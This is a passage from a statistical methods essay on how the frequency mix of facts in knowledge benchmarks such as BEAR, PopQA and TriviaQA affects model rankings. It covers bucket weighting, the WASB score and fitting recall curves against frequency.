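| Head only | 59.3% | 39.2% | 20.1 |
| Equal thirds | 41.7% | 27.9% | 13.8 |
| In proportion to the number of titles | 10.9% | 10.7% | 0.2 |

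The near-tie in the last row is weak evidence that the two models know equally much about films, even rare ones. Sun, Xu and colleagues told the models to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence, and GPT-4 gave no answer to 74% of the tail questions, against 44% for Llama 2. When GPT-4 did answer, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 19% for Llama 2. Some of the near-tie may therefore reflect GPT-4's caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

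PopQA results from 2022 show a similar pattern without that complication. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that GPT-3 scored 35% on the whole test and a GPT-Neo model with 20 billion parameters scored 25%. On the 4,000 least popular of the roughly 14,000 questions, they scored 19% and 16%, which implies scores of about 41% and 29% on the rest. GPT-3 led by 3 points on the least popular questions and by about 12 on the others, so its ten-point overall lead depends on how many of each the test includes.

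Rare facts can also widen the accuracy gap between models. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which builds test sets with a chosen mix of popular and obscure entities, reports that smaller models have more trouble with rare facts. This does not contradict the PopQA results. Where recall curves are S-shaped, a stronger and a weaker model both do badly on extremely rare facts and well on extremely common ones. The stronger model's lead is largest in between, where it has learned many facts that the weaker one has not. Adding rarer facts to a test widens the gap if they fall in this middle range, and narrows it if they are too rare for either model.

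The two Llama-type models that Christoph and colleagues trained, with 208 million and 360 million parameters, roughly follow this pattern. The larger model leads by 2 to 6 points in every bucket up to 255 occurrences, by 9 points from 256 to 511, and by 2 points from 512 to 1,023. Above 1,023 occurrences it no longer leads, and it scores lower than the smaller model in three of the top four buckets.

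### When the ranking can reverse

Changing the mix can reverse the ranking of two models only if each is more accurate than the other in at least one bucket. On films, for example, GPT-4 is more accurate than Llama 2 on head, torso and tail questions, so it would rank higher under any mix of the three.

Christoph and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger model for each of four architectures. The smaller models have 172 to 247 million parameters and the larger ones 355 to 432 million. GPT-2 and Llama are transformers, the usual design for language models, while xLSTM and Mamba2 process text in other ways. The table gives the accuracy of all eight models on BEAR.

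| Architecture | Below 1,024 occurrences: smaller model | Below 1,024: larger model | 1,024 or more: smaller model | 1,024 or more: larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.2% | 28.6% | 83.4% | 87.5% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 32.7% | 88.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 26.4% | 29.0% | 79.4% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 26.8% | 30.5% | 82.2% | 81.4% |

For facts with fewer than 1,024 occurrences, the larger model scores higher in every architecture. At higher frequencies, the smaller Llama and Mamba2 models score higher than the larger ones.

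For the Llama pair, the larger model leads by 3.6 points on the less frequent facts and trails by 3.3 on the more frequent ones. If a share h of the test consists of the more frequent facts, the larger model's lead is

3.6 × (1 − h) − 3.3 × h = 3.6 − 6.9h

In BEAR, the share of high-frequency facts, h, is about 0.03, so the larger model leads by 3.4 points. If each model's accuracy within each group stayed the same, the lead would reach zero at h = 3.6 / 6.9, or about 0.52. The smaller model would rank first on tests with a higher h.

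The evidence for this reversal is weak because it depends on only 248 facts. The smaller model answered about 220 of them correctly and the larger one 212. The standard error of a measured proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), is 2.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.2 for the larger. If the two results are independent, the difference of 3.3 points has a standard error of 3.0. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points in the smaller model's favour to 3 points in the larger model's favour.

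Both models were tested on the same facts, so their results are not independent, and a paired comparison could be more precise. It uses only the facts that one model got right and the other got wrong. The smaller model missed 28 facts, and the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the larger model got no more than two of those right. This seems unlikely, because the two models would have to make almost the same mistakes.

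BEAR-big adds little evidence. On its 539 facts with 1,024 or more occurrences, the smaller Llama model scored 83.8% and the larger one 82.0%, a lead of about ten facts. But BEAR-big contains the BEAR facts, which may account for eight of those ten. The exact overlap is uncertain because the two tests offer different lists of possible answers.

The results of the other architectures also make it doubtful that small models have a real advantage. Averaged over all four pairs, the larger models lead by 0.7 points on BEAR's high-frequency facts and by 3.1 points on the rest. Christoph and colleagues conclude only that larger models may not memorise very frequent facts much better. The data support this weaker claim, which already implies that a test of common facts would miss most of the difference between these models. A test would need more than 800 high-frequency facts for a 3.3-point reversal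 to reach even two standard errors, if the results were independent.

A comparison between architectures gives a stronger candidate. The larger Mamba2 model beats the smaller Llama model on BEAR overall, 32.1% to 31.0%. It leads by 1.4 points on the less frequent facts but trails by 7.3 on the more frequent ones, so the order would change if the more frequent facts made up more than about 16% of the test. The 7.3-point difference is 2.3 times its standard error, and BEAR-big shows a 4.4-point difference in the same direction. However, the eight models form 28 pairs, and the largest gaps among so many comparisons tend to be partly luck. The standard error also doesn't include variation between training runs, which could be as large as these differences.

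### A bound on the distortion

A researcher can put an upper limit on how much a test's mix could distort a comparison, even without knowing the accuracy in every bucket. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, by Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the makers of Head-to-Tail, proves such a limit. They place each question on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), so a test is a set of points on that scale. The test's users have a separate target distribution of difficulty, which reflects what they want the score to measure.

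The theorem uses two quantities, W and L. W is the Wasserstein distance between the test and the target, the smallest average distance the test's questions would have to move along the scale to be spread the same way as the target's. If the test puts all its questions at 0.3 and the target puts them all at 0.5, W is 0.2. L is the fastest rate at which one model's lead over the other changes along the scale. If that rate is 2 points per tenth of the scale, L is 20 points.

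Let D_test be the lead measured on the test and D_target the lead under the target distribution. The theorem states that

|D_test − D_target| ≤ L × W

So if the lead under the target is larger than L × W, the test must rank the models in the same order as the target.

To prove this, we match each bit of the test's sand with the place it moves to. The lead changes by at most L times the distance between those two places, so averaged over all the sand, the total change is at most L times the average distance moved. This is true of any way of moving the sand. W is defined as the shortest possible average distance, so the total change is at most L times W.

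The proof needs only a scale on which to place the questions, so it also works with frequency in place of difficulty, provided that the average lead at each frequency is the same in the test and the target. That condition would hold if facts of equal frequency were equally hard.

The Llama pair offers a simple check of the theorem if facts with fewer than 1,024 occurrences are placed at 0 and all others at 1. The lead changes from 3.6 points to −3.3 across this scale, so L is 6.9. With BEAR as the target, the lead is 3.4 points, so the theorem rules out a reversal as long as W is below 3.4 / 6.9, or 0.49. On this scale, W is the difference between the two test sets' shares of high-frequency facts. BEAR's share is 0.03, so the threshold is 0.03 + 0.49 = 0.52, the same as before.

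The bound is exact with two buckets but can be far too cautious with more. Across the 15 buckets that Christoph and colleagues use, the lead jumps by as much as 7 points between neighbours, so L is about 98 points if the buckets are spaced evenly from 0 to 1. The theorem then guarantees the ranking only if the facts move by less than half a bucket on average, because the bound covers the worst case, in which the lead falls at its fastest rate wherever the two mixes differ. Some of the largest jumps probably also come from chance, since the top bucket has only 39 facts. When bucket accuracies are available, computing the new weighted average is more informative than using the bound.

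Sun, Yu and colleagues also extend the theorem to scores that vary by chance. For n questions with k independent answers to each, they add √(2 ln(2/δ) / (nk)) to the bound, where δ is the accepted probability of error. With 1,000 questions, one answer to each and δ = 5%, this term is 8.6 points. With ten answers to each question, it falls to 2.7 points. Many differences between models on public leaderboards are smaller than this, so the bound often cannot guarantee the order of closely ranked models, even when the mix is perfect.

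The study measured W, the distance between a test's distribution of question difficulties and an even spread from easiest to hardest, for 25 tests of mathematics, coding, science and other skills. Difficulties were estimated from models' answers. W ranged from 0.036 to 0.178 and was at least 0.10 for ten of the tests. If one model's lead over another changed steadily by 20 points from the easiest questions to the hardest, the measured lead could be off by up to 3.6 points on a test with a W of 0.178.

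They argue for the uniform target because it favours no part of the scale when nobody knows where the models differ. Factual tests have more natural targets, such as all the facts in a database or the questions that people ask. The second is hard to construct because, as Sun, Xu and colleagues point out, the operators of the main search engines and language models do not publish their query logs.

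### The profiles of well-known tests

How researchers collect questions largely determines a test's mix of frequent and rare facts. People rarely write trivia about obscure things, which helps explain why most TriviaQA questions have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in Kandpal and colleagues' counts. Those counts leave out questions with no relevant documents. They also include some documents that don't state the fact, and excluding these would lower the range to roughly 30 to 30,000. Even so, TriviaQA mostly tests facts that a model has had many chances to learn.

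The mix of frequent and rare facts is less clear in Natural Questions, a test built from Google searches. *When Not to Trust Language Models* describes it as consisting mostly of questions about popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. That comparison used the least popular entity in each question, which should, if anything, make the subjects look more obscure than they are. Yet when Gu, Jedidi and Lin counted documents in nanochat's training text, most of the questions whose answers they found there had no more than 20 confirmed documents. The same was true of SQuAD, a test built from Wikipedia passages.

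The two findings are compatible because people often search for obscure details about famous subjects, and page views measure only the subject's fame. Gu, Jedidi and Lin also counted more strictly than Kandpal and colleagues, including only documents confirmed to answer the question. The difference between their profile for Natural Questions and the one for TriviaQA therefore partly reflects the corpus and the counting method, so we can't tell from it alone how much rarer the facts in Natural Questions are.

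PopQA's makers deliberately favored popular subjects, although the test is known for its long-tail facts. They drew facts of 16 relations from Wikidata and kept a fact only if f was greater than exp(8R − 6), where f is how often the subject's names appear in an 800-megabyte sample of web text and R is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn for each fact. The chance of keeping a fact therefore rises by 29 percentage points for each tenfold increase in f, until it reaches 100%. The makers stopped sampling a relation once it had 2,000 facts. They explain that without the popularity rule, rare subjects would have dominated the test and left too few popular ones to study.

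Even after this adjustment, PopQA contains few very common facts. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, few questions in either PopQA or EntityQuestions have subject-and-relation counts above 1,000. To fill this range, the researchers built WiTQA, a test of 14,837 questions, by sampling from each frequency range separately.

Exact profiles of BEAR and BEAR-big are available from one corpus and one counting method. In the Wikipedia text that Christoph and colleagues used, 12% of BEAR's facts have a count of zero, and the median fact occurs 8 to 15 times. In BEAR-big, 31% have a count of zero, and the median fact occurs two or three times. Facts with 1,024 or more occurrences make up 3.2% of BEAR and 1.3% of BEAR-big. Both shares are far below the 52% at which the two Llama models might swap ranks, so neither test has enough very common facts to show whether they would.

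## Weighted accuracy over frequency buckets

Raw accuracy weights each frequency bucket by its share of the test's facts. A researcher who knows how often each fact appears in the training text can instead measure accuracy in each bucket, then average the results with weights that are fixed in advance and used for every test set.

### Replacing the test's own shares

Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. A pollster whose sample contains too many pensioners works out the result for each age group, then weights the groups by their shares of the population. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to 5.1 million sampled web pages, sorted into cells by language, length, type of domain and how central the domain is in the web's network of links. The sample deliberately included every domain in the most central group, so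 a plain average would have been biased. The researchers estimated the share of AI-generated text in each cell and weighted the cells by their numbers of pages in the whole crawl, which gave a figure of about 24% for August 2026.

Visokay and colleagues state that the method assumes the make-up of the target population is known and the sampled pages in each cell are representative of the unsampled pages in that cell. In a factual test, the cells are the frequency buckets, and the second assumption becomes the equal-difficulty assumption, that facts of equal frequency are on average equally hard whichever test set they come from.

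Language-model researchers have post-stratified by difficulty instead of frequency. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites the prompts of existing tests in different writing styles. Some rewrites fail, and the successful ones may include too many easy questions. The study therefore groups questions by their average score across all its models and weights each group by its share of the original test.

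The argument for fixed weights is short. Let s_b(T) be the share of test set T's facts that fall in bucket b, and a_b(T) the model's accuracy on them. Raw accuracy averages the a_b(T) with the shares s_b(T) as weights. Weighted accuracy replaces the shares with fixed weights v_b that add up to 1:

weighted accuracy of T = Σ v_b × a_b(T)

Suppose the model's accuracy in each bucket is the same in every test set, so we can write a_b(T) as a_b. Weighted accuracy is then Σ v_b × a_b, which doesn't depend on T. Raw accuracy still depends on T through the shares.

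For example, the larger Llama model has a raw accuracy of 34.4% on BEAR. If its accuracy within each frequency group stayed the same, its raw accuracy would be 59% on a test with equal numbers of facts below and above 1,024 occurrences. Giving each group a fixed weight of one half produces a weighted accuracy of 59% on both tests.

If accuracy within the buckets differs between two test sets, T and U, fixed weights remove only part of the gap. A formula that Kitagawa published in 1955, and that Visokay and colleagues use, separates the parts:

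raw(T) − raw(U) = Σ ½[s_b(T) + s_b(U)] × [a_b(T) − a_b(U)] + Σ ½[a_b(T) + a_b(U)] × [s_b(T) − s_b(U)]

The sum with the difference in shares is the effect of the profile. Fixed weights eliminate this sum and leave the differences in accuracy, now multiplied by v_b.

### The weights decide what the score means

Under this assumption, any fixed weights make the score independent of the profile, so that independence is no reason to prefer one set of weights over another. The choice depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) lists three sources for the weights: records of how people use a system, a defined population, or a mixture the researcher chooses.

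In the web study, weighting by page counts gives the share of pages that contain AI-generated text. Visokay and colleagues also describe weighting by PageRank, a measure of how central a domain is, to approximate what a person following links at random would see. This gives more weight to central domains. AI-generated text was on 11.6% of pages in the most central group and 27.5% in the least central, so that person should see less of it than the page count suggests.

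Researchers face a similar choice when evaluating models on word inflection, such as producing "best" from "well". Sourada and Straková (2025) report both type accuracy, which counts every word form once, and token accuracy, which counts each form as often as it occurs in a corpus, in *Corpus Frequencies in Morphological Inflection*. They consider token accuracy closer to real use because people mostly enter common words. It can also show that one model is better than another on common words when type accuracy does not.

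The effect on a factual score can be large. In the earlier example, a corpus states 10,000 facts with frequencies that follow Zipf's law. Suppose the facts are divided into buckets that start at frequencies of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a model recalls 15% of the facts in the lowest bucket and 5 percentage points more in each bucket above it, up to 80% in the highest.

| What the weights represent | 1 occurrence | 2–3 | 4–7 | 8 or more | Score |
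|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fact equally | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Every statement in the corpus equally | 7% | 7% | 7% | 79% | 47.9% |
| Rare facts only, two buckets equally | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |

All three scores describe the same model correctly. The 20% score suits someone who wants to replace a database with the model. The 47.9% score is closer to what users would experience if they ask about facts roughly as often as texts state them.

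There is also a case for concentrating on rare facts. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that current evaluation practices hide rare but consequential failures. Their examples of long-tail knowledge include rare diseases and local statutes, where a wrong answer could do more harm than one about a film.

A change of weights doesn't always affect the ranking of models. Hait rescored 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, with three sets of weights. One counted subjects equally, one counted questions equally, and one doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The best model scored 79.7%, 79.6% and 77.6% respectively, and the order of all 15 models was the same each time. However, these sets of weights were fairly similar, and they applied to subjects rather than frequency buckets. In the film example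 above, accuracy varied far more between buckets, and so did the weights.

### The WASB formula

Christoph and colleagues wanted to measure sample efficiency, meaning how well a model learns facts from few exposures, so they chose weights that favour rare facts. Their weighted accuracy score on frequency buckets, or WASB, is

WASB = Σ w_i × acc_i / Σ w_i

where acc_i is the accuracy in bucket i. The weight w_i is exp(−0.05 × l_i) if the bucket's lower bound l_i is at least 1, and zero otherwise. A bucket includes its lower bound and excludes its upper one. The bounds double from one bucket to the next, which gives the following weights.

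| Occurrences | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.951 | 23.6% |
| 2–3 | 0.905 | 22.4% |
| 4–7 | 0.819 | 20.3% |
| 8–15 | 0.670 | 16.6% |
| 16–31 | 0.449 | 11.1% |
| 32–63 | 0.202 | 5.0% |
| 64–127 | 0.041 | 1.0% |
| 128 or more, all buckets together | 0.002 | 0.04% |

The three buckets for facts with 1 to 7 occurrences carry 66% of the weight. A model that went from recalling none of the facts with 128 or more occurrences to recalling all of them would gain only 0.04 points. WASB therefore cannot show any advantage that some smaller models may have on very frequent facts.

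In the Zipf example, the model's WASB is 24.4%, compared with 20.0% when every fact counts equally. WASB is higher because half of the facts in that corpus appear only once, and it gives them less than a quarter of the weight. WASB therefore gives rare facts more weight than BEAR's own mix does, but possibly less than a complete list of facts would. It is best read as an index for comparing models, not as an estimate of accuracy on any natural collection of facts or questions.

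On BEAR, the eight models that Christoph and colleagues trained have WASB scores 5.7 to 6.9 points below their raw accuracies, but their ranking hardly changes. The smaller Llama model drops from third to fourth, behind the larger xLSTM, and the two weakest models swap places. In both cases, the models' WASB scores differ by only 0.1 points, which is too little to be meaningful.

On BEAR-big, WASB is within 0.3 points of raw accuracy for every model, probably because two effects cancel out. WASB leaves out the 31% of facts with a count of zero, which raises the score because the models presumably do badly on them. It also gives little weight to frequent facts, which lowers the score.

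The larger Llama model has a WASB of 27.9% on BEAR and 20.1% on BEAR-big. Its raw accuracies are 34.4% and 20.1%, so fixed weights reduce the gap from 14.3 points to 7.8. The remaining gap must come from differences within buckets, such as BEAR-big's longer lists of possible answers, which make lucky guesses less likely.

Several features of the formula are hard to justify on principle. One is that it assigns weights to buckets rather than to individual facts, so moving a boundary changes how much the facts near it count. For example, splitting the bucket of 4 to 7 occurrences into 4–5 and 6–7 would produce two buckets with weights of 0.819 and 0.741. Facts with 4 to 7 occurrences would then carry 33% of the total weight instead of 20%, even though the facts and the model were the same.

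The score also depends on the constant 0.05. If it were 0.01, the buckets from 1 to 7 occurrences would have 46% of the weight, and the model in the Zipf example would score 29.6%. If it were 0.1, those buckets would have 78% of the weight, and the model would score 22.3%. Christoph and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a robust way to set the boundaries and weights.

A bigger limitation is that the weights depend on absolute counts. They suit a corpus of five billion tokens, in which a typical BEAR fact occurs about ten times. In a web corpus of several trillion tokens, the same fact may occur thousands of times and would have almost no weight. If a test's rarest facts were in the bucket from 64 to 127, that bucket would get 96% of the weight. To compare models trained on corpora of very different sizes, a researcher would have to rescale the weights, and it isn't obvious how.

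The weight jumps from zero to its maximum between a count of zero and a count of one, so counting errors distort WASB most there. One coincidental match is enough to move a fact from no weight to the most heavily weighted bucket, and a fact gets no weight if the counting program misses every statement of it.

### Wide, empty and thin buckets

The invariance argument depends on treating all facts in a bucket as equally frequent. In a wide bucket, frequencies vary, so one test's facts may cluster near the bottom and another's near the top. If accuracy rises by ten points for each tenfold increase in frequency, roughly the rate for BLOOM-176B on TriviaQA, accuracy in a bucket from 10 to 99 occurrences could differ by up to ten points between two tests purely because of where their facts lie within it. In a bucket whose highest frequency is only twice its lowest, the difference is at most three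 points. WASB's buckets are narrow where its weights are large, which keeps this problem small.

Narrower buckets are more likely to be empty, however, and an empty bucket has no accuracy to average. The usual solution is to leave it out and divide by the sum of the remaining weights. Visokay and colleagues do this with cells that contain no sampled pages. But the weights then depend on which buckets the test fills, which is part of its profile. If a test had no facts below 16 occurrences, the model in the Zipf example would have a WASB of 37.1% instead of 24.4%. Counting empty buckets as 0% would keep the weights fixed but would penalise the model for facts that weren't tested.

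The measured accuracy of a bucket with only a few facts is right on average, but any single measurement can be far off, and a large weight makes that error count heavily in the final score. Suppose a 1,000-question test contains five facts that occur exactly once. Together they have 23.6% of WASB's weight, so one answer moves the score by 4.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for raw accuracy.

The loss of precision follows from a standard formula, which Hait gives for comparisons between two systems. For a single model's accuracy, it reads

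standard error = √( Σ v_b² × p_b × (1 − p_b) / n_b )

where v_b is the weight of bucket b, p_b the model's true accuracy there and n_b the number of questions. To keep the arithmetic short, use only two buckets. Facts with fewer than eight occurrences have two thirds of the weight, close to WASB's split, and the model recalls 20% of them. It recalls 50% of the other facts, so its weighted accuracy is 30%.

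With 667 rare facts and 333 frequent ones, the standard error is 1.4 points. With 50 rare facts and 950 frequent ones, it is 3.8 points, about the same as for a 131-question test in which two thirds of the questions concern rare facts. Nearly all of the error comes from the 50 rare facts, so adding more frequent ones would barely reduce it.

Even so, weighting is worthwhile in this example. The raw accuracy on the unbalanced test would be 48.5%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. That is more precise than the weighted estimate, but it is 18.5 points above the 30% the researcher wanted to measure.

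A researcher who picks the weights before collecting questions can avoid most of the loss. The best method, Neyman allocation, makes the number of questions in each bucket proportional to v_b × √(p_b × (1 − p_b)). Here that means 615 rare facts and 385 frequent ones, which gives a standard error of 1.37 points, compared with 1.38 for the two-to-one split. Sampling in proportion to the weights is therefore good enough, and it doesn't require knowing the accuracies beforehand.

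For existing tests, Christoph and colleagues suggest a confidence coefficient to account for the uncertainty in small buckets. If this means giving small buckets less weight, the score would be steadier but would again depend partly on the test's profile, because the number of facts in each bucket would influence the weights. A researcher could instead keep the weights and report the standard error. Another option is to estimate each bucket's accuracy partly from neighbouring buckets. Visokay and colleagues do this for their groups of domains, with a statistical model that assumes groups next to each other in centrality have similar values. Recall changes gradually with frequency, so the same method should work for frequency buckets.

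### Correcting for estimated difficulty

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies a cruder correction and reports how much it helped. The benchmark generates new questions from Wikidata for every run. Each question names a randomly chosen entity and asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. The model earns one point for each correct fact, or one point out of three if it declines to answer.

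Because the questions change, some runs are harder than others. Robertson and colleagues estimate each question's difficulty from the entity's popularity and the kinds of facts requested. Popularity combines page views, the length of the Wikipedia article and several other statistics. They then calculate

weighted accuracy = accuracy × (estimated difficulty of the run / average difficulty of all runs)

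Robertson and colleagues tested 25 models in ten runs of 150 questions each. If the correction removed differences in difficulty, a model's scores should vary less from run to run. The average standard deviation across models fell from 2.57 to 2.45 points, while mean accuracy barely changed, from 45.30% to 45.25%. They present this as evidence of a fairer and more stable benchmark, but a reduction of 0.12 points is very small.

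One reason is that their estimates predict difficulty only moderately well. The rank correlation between a question's estimated difficulty and the score it received was −0.40. If the Pearson correlation were also −0.40, the best possible linear correction would remove 0.40², or 16%, of the variance. The standard deviation would then fall by only 0.22 points, to about 2.35. This limit is rough because the correlation pools answers from many models, and the estimates might predict a single model's scores better.

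The form of the correction may account for some of the remaining shortfall. It multiplies every model's accuracy by the same factor when a run is equally hard for each of them, but a strong model may lose much less accuracy on obscure entities than a weak one. Partial credit for declining to answer further weakens the link between difficulty and score. GPT-5-mini declined half of the questions and received a third of the marks for each one it declined, however obscure the entity was.

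Most of the variation between runs probably doesn't come from differences in average difficulty, since every run draws its 150 questions in the same way and the averages should be similar. The runs still differ by chance in which facts come up. The models also ran with their default settings, under which answers can vary, and the automatic fact checker agreed with human judges only 88% of the time. Reweighting cannot remove these sources of noise.

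The small gain is therefore weak evidence against weighting by frequency bucket, which addresses larger differences between test sets. When Christoph and colleagues drew two samples from BEAR with opposite mixes of frequent and rare facts, WASB varied less between them than raw accuracy did.

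## Fitting a curve of recall against frequency

WASB becomes unstable when a bucket contains few facts or none. Christoph and colleagues' second metric avoids buckets. It assumes that every model's recall curve has the same general shape, fits a curve of that shape to the model's answers, and summarises it with one number, α_m, which measures how fast recall rises with frequency. If the assumed shape is right, a test of rare facts and a test of common facts should give the same α_m, apart from random variation. But in the published results, the fitted curve is far too low for very frequent facts, so α_m still depends partly on which facts a test contains.

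### The formula

The curve gives the probability that model m answers correctly about a fact with x counted occurrences:

F(x) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀ / (1 + x)^α_m)

The expression in brackets is the error rate. Its second term shrinks as a power of the frequency. This idea is borrowed from neural scaling laws, which describe how a model's error in predicting text falls as its training data grows.

L₀ is the error rate that remains however often a fact appears, for example because the test lists a wrong answer. When a fact has zero occurrences, 1 + x equals 1, so the curve starts at 1 − L₀ − x₀. x₀ therefore determines how often a model correctly answers questions about facts that the counting program never found. Christoph and colleagues suggest that these correct answers come from occurrences the program missed, related facts or educated guesses.

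Each doubling of 1 + x multiplies the second term by 2^(−α_m). When α_m is 0.100, each doubling reduces the term by about 7%, so halving the term takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times as many occurrences. When α_m is 0.120, halving the term takes about 320 times as many. A model with a higher α_m therefore learns more from the same number of occurrences.

### Fitting eight models together

To fit the curve, Christoph and colleagues look for the parameters that make the models' actual answers most probable. If the curve gives a fact a 29% chance of a correct answer, a correct answer has a likelihood of 0.29 and a wrong one 0.71. Multiplying these numbers over all facts and models gives the likelihood of the whole set of answers:

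P = ∏ₘ ∏ᵢ [T_{m,i} × F(xᵢ) + (1 − T_{m,i}) × (1 − F(xᵢ))]

where T_{m,i} is 1 if model m answered fact i correctly and 0 if it did not. A computer then searches for the L₀, x₀ and α_m values that maximise this product, in practice by minimising its negative logarithm.

With eight models and 7,731 facts, the product has 61,848 factors but only ten parameters: L₀ and x₀, which all models share, and a separate α_m for each model. Sharing L₀ and x₀ makes the α_m values comparable. Otherwise, a model could have a higher α_m simply because its curve started lower. But if one model guesses better than another about facts it never saw, that difference can only show up in α_m.

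The best fit has L₀ = 0.00 and x₀ = 0.88, so every curve starts at 12%. These are the results on BEAR.

| Model | Parameters | Raw accuracy | WASB | α_m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smaller | 209 million | 28.0% | 21.8% | 0.084 |
| Llama, smaller | 208 million | 31.0% | 24.1% | 0.103 |
| xLSTM, smaller | 247 million | 28.1% | 21.7% | 0.086 |
| Mamba2, smaller | 172 million | 28.6% | 22.9% | 0.087 |
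| GPT-2, larger | 355 million | 30.4% | 24.0% | 0.098 |
| Llama, larger | 360 million | 34.4% | 27.9% | 0.120 |
| xLSTM, larger | 406 million | 30.7% | 24.2% | 0.100 |
| Mamba2, larger | 432 million | 32.1% | 26.2% | 0.106 |

α_m puts the eight models in exactly the same order as raw accuracy. On a single test, then, it adds nothing to the ranking of these models. It would be more useful for comparing models that took different tests, where raw accuracy is misleading.

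Christoph and colleagues recommend that later studies reuse their L₀ and x₀, which they regard as properties of the test set. A researcher with a single model would then have to estimate only the third parameter. However, the reused values apply only to the same test and counting method, and even BEAR-big gives a slightly different x₀, 0.92.

### Why any mix of facts would do

Suppose the formula is right, so that some setting of the parameters gives the model's true probability of a correct answer at every frequency. Consider only the facts with x occurrences, and let p be the model's true probability of answering them correctly. If the curve predicts F for these facts, the average log-likelihood per fact is

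p × ln F + (1 − p) × ln(1 − F)

This average is highest when F equals p, so the true parameters maximise it at every frequency and also maximise any weighted sum of the averages. A test's frequency profile only changes the weights. The fit therefore finds the true curve whatever the profile, provided the test has enough facts, spread over enough frequencies to determine the parameters. Comparing two test sets this way also requires the equal-difficulty assumption, since p must be the same in both.

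The profile still affects precision. If L₀ is 0 and x₀ is already known, the standard error of α_m is approximately

1 / √( Σ u² × (1 − F) / F ), with u = ln(1 + x)

where the sum runs over the facts in the test. A fact with no occurrences adds nothing to the sum, because all curves start at the same point. The table applies the formula to the smaller Llama model, whose α_m is 0.103, for tests of 1,000 facts that all have the same frequency.

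| Occurrences of every fact | Predicted accuracy | Standard error of α_m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.021 |
| 7 | 29% | 0.010 |
| 100 | 45% | 0.006 |
| 1,023 | 57% | 0.005 |

The α_m values of the eight models span only 0.036, so a test of 1,000 facts seen once could hardly distinguish the best model from the worst. About 17 facts seen once provide as much information about α_m as one fact seen 1,023 times. The metric's precision comes mostly from common facts, which is a drawback because it is meant to measure how well models learn rare ones.

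If x₀ is also unknown, a narrow range of frequencies can leave the curve undetermined. For example, x₀ = 0.88 with α_m = 0.103 and x₀ = 0.95 with α_m = 0.140 both predict 29% recall at seven occurrences, so testing only facts with seven occurrences can't show which curve is right, however many facts are tested. The curves differ at other frequencies. The first predicts 12% recall at zero occurrences and 57% at 1,023, while the second predicts 5% and 64%.

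Researchers who study perception face the same design problem when they fit psychometric functions, which relate a person's chance of a correct response to the strength of a stimulus. They often choose each stimulus based on earlier responses, so that they test the strengths that are most informative about the curve. *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs* (2022) shows that this biases the estimated slope in small samples. A test writer can avoid the bias by deciding how many facts to take from each frequency range before seeing any of the model's answers.

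### Checking the curve against measured accuracy

With the published parameters, the curve for the smaller Llama model reaches 57% at 1,023 occurrences, but the model correctly answered 88.7% of facts with 1,024 or more occurrences. Rounding in the parameters changes the 57% by less than half a point.

Some facts in this group occur far more than 1,024 times, but not often enough to close the gap. The curve reaches only 66% at 10,000 occurrences and 73% at 100,000. It would reach 88.7% at about 450 million occurrences, but the whole training corpus has only about 200 million sentences, assuming 25 tokens per sentence.

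The other models' curves are also too low for frequent facts. They reach between 51% and 62% at 1,023 occurrences, while the models' measured accuracies above that point range from 79% to 88%. These large errors have little effect on the fit because only 3.2% of BEAR's facts are in this group, so an error of 30 points there changes the predicted overall accuracy by only about one point.

The fitted curve is slightly too high at low frequencies. WASB gives nearly all its weight to facts with 1 to 63 occurrences, so applying its weights to the curve shows how well the curve fits rare facts. For the smaller Llama model, this gives about 26.6%, compared with a measured WASB of 24.1%. The curve overestimates WASB for all eight models, by roughly one to three points. Actual recall is therefore lower than the curve on rare facts and much higher on common ones.

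The curve also mispredicts the difference between smaller and larger models. All curves start at 12% and then spread apart, so the formula predicts that a larger model's lead grows with frequency up to several thousand occurrences. At 1,023 occurrences, the predicted lead averages 5 points across the four architectures. The measured lead on these frequent facts averages only 0.7 points, which is smaller than the lead on rarer facts.

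The fitted L₀ of zero deserves caution for the same reason. Christoph and colleagues take it as a sign that BEAR's answers are generally correct. An error rate can't be negative, so zero is the lowest value L₀ could take. The fitted curve is already too low at high frequencies, and a higher L₀ would have lowered it further. The fit could therefore give L₀ = 0 even if some of BEAR's answers were wrong.

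### What a wrong shape does to α_m

If no setting of the parameters matches the true curve everywhere, the fitted curve matches recall best at the frequencies where most of the test's facts are. A different mix of facts therefore gives a different fitted curve.

The same problem arises when statisticians fit straight lines to curved relationships. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Assumption Lean Regression*. Suppose income depends on education in the same way for men and women, but the relationship is curved and the two groups have different levels of education. An analyst who fits a straight line to each group gets different slopes, and may wrongly conclude that education affects income differently for men and women.

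*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) extends the argument to maximum-likelihood fits like the one for α_m. The paper calls a fitted quantity well-specified if it does not depend on where the observations lie, so α_m is well-specified if it does not depend on the test's frequency profile.

We can roughly estimate how much α_m can vary for the smaller Llama model by fixing x₀ at 0.88 and L₀ at 0, then finding the α_m that reproduces the measured accuracy on each set of facts.

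| Facts used | α_m, smaller Llama |
|---|---|
| Mostly rare facts, with WASB's weights | about 0.08 |
| All of BEAR (published fit) | 0.103 |
| Only facts with 1,024 or more occurrences | about 0.27 |

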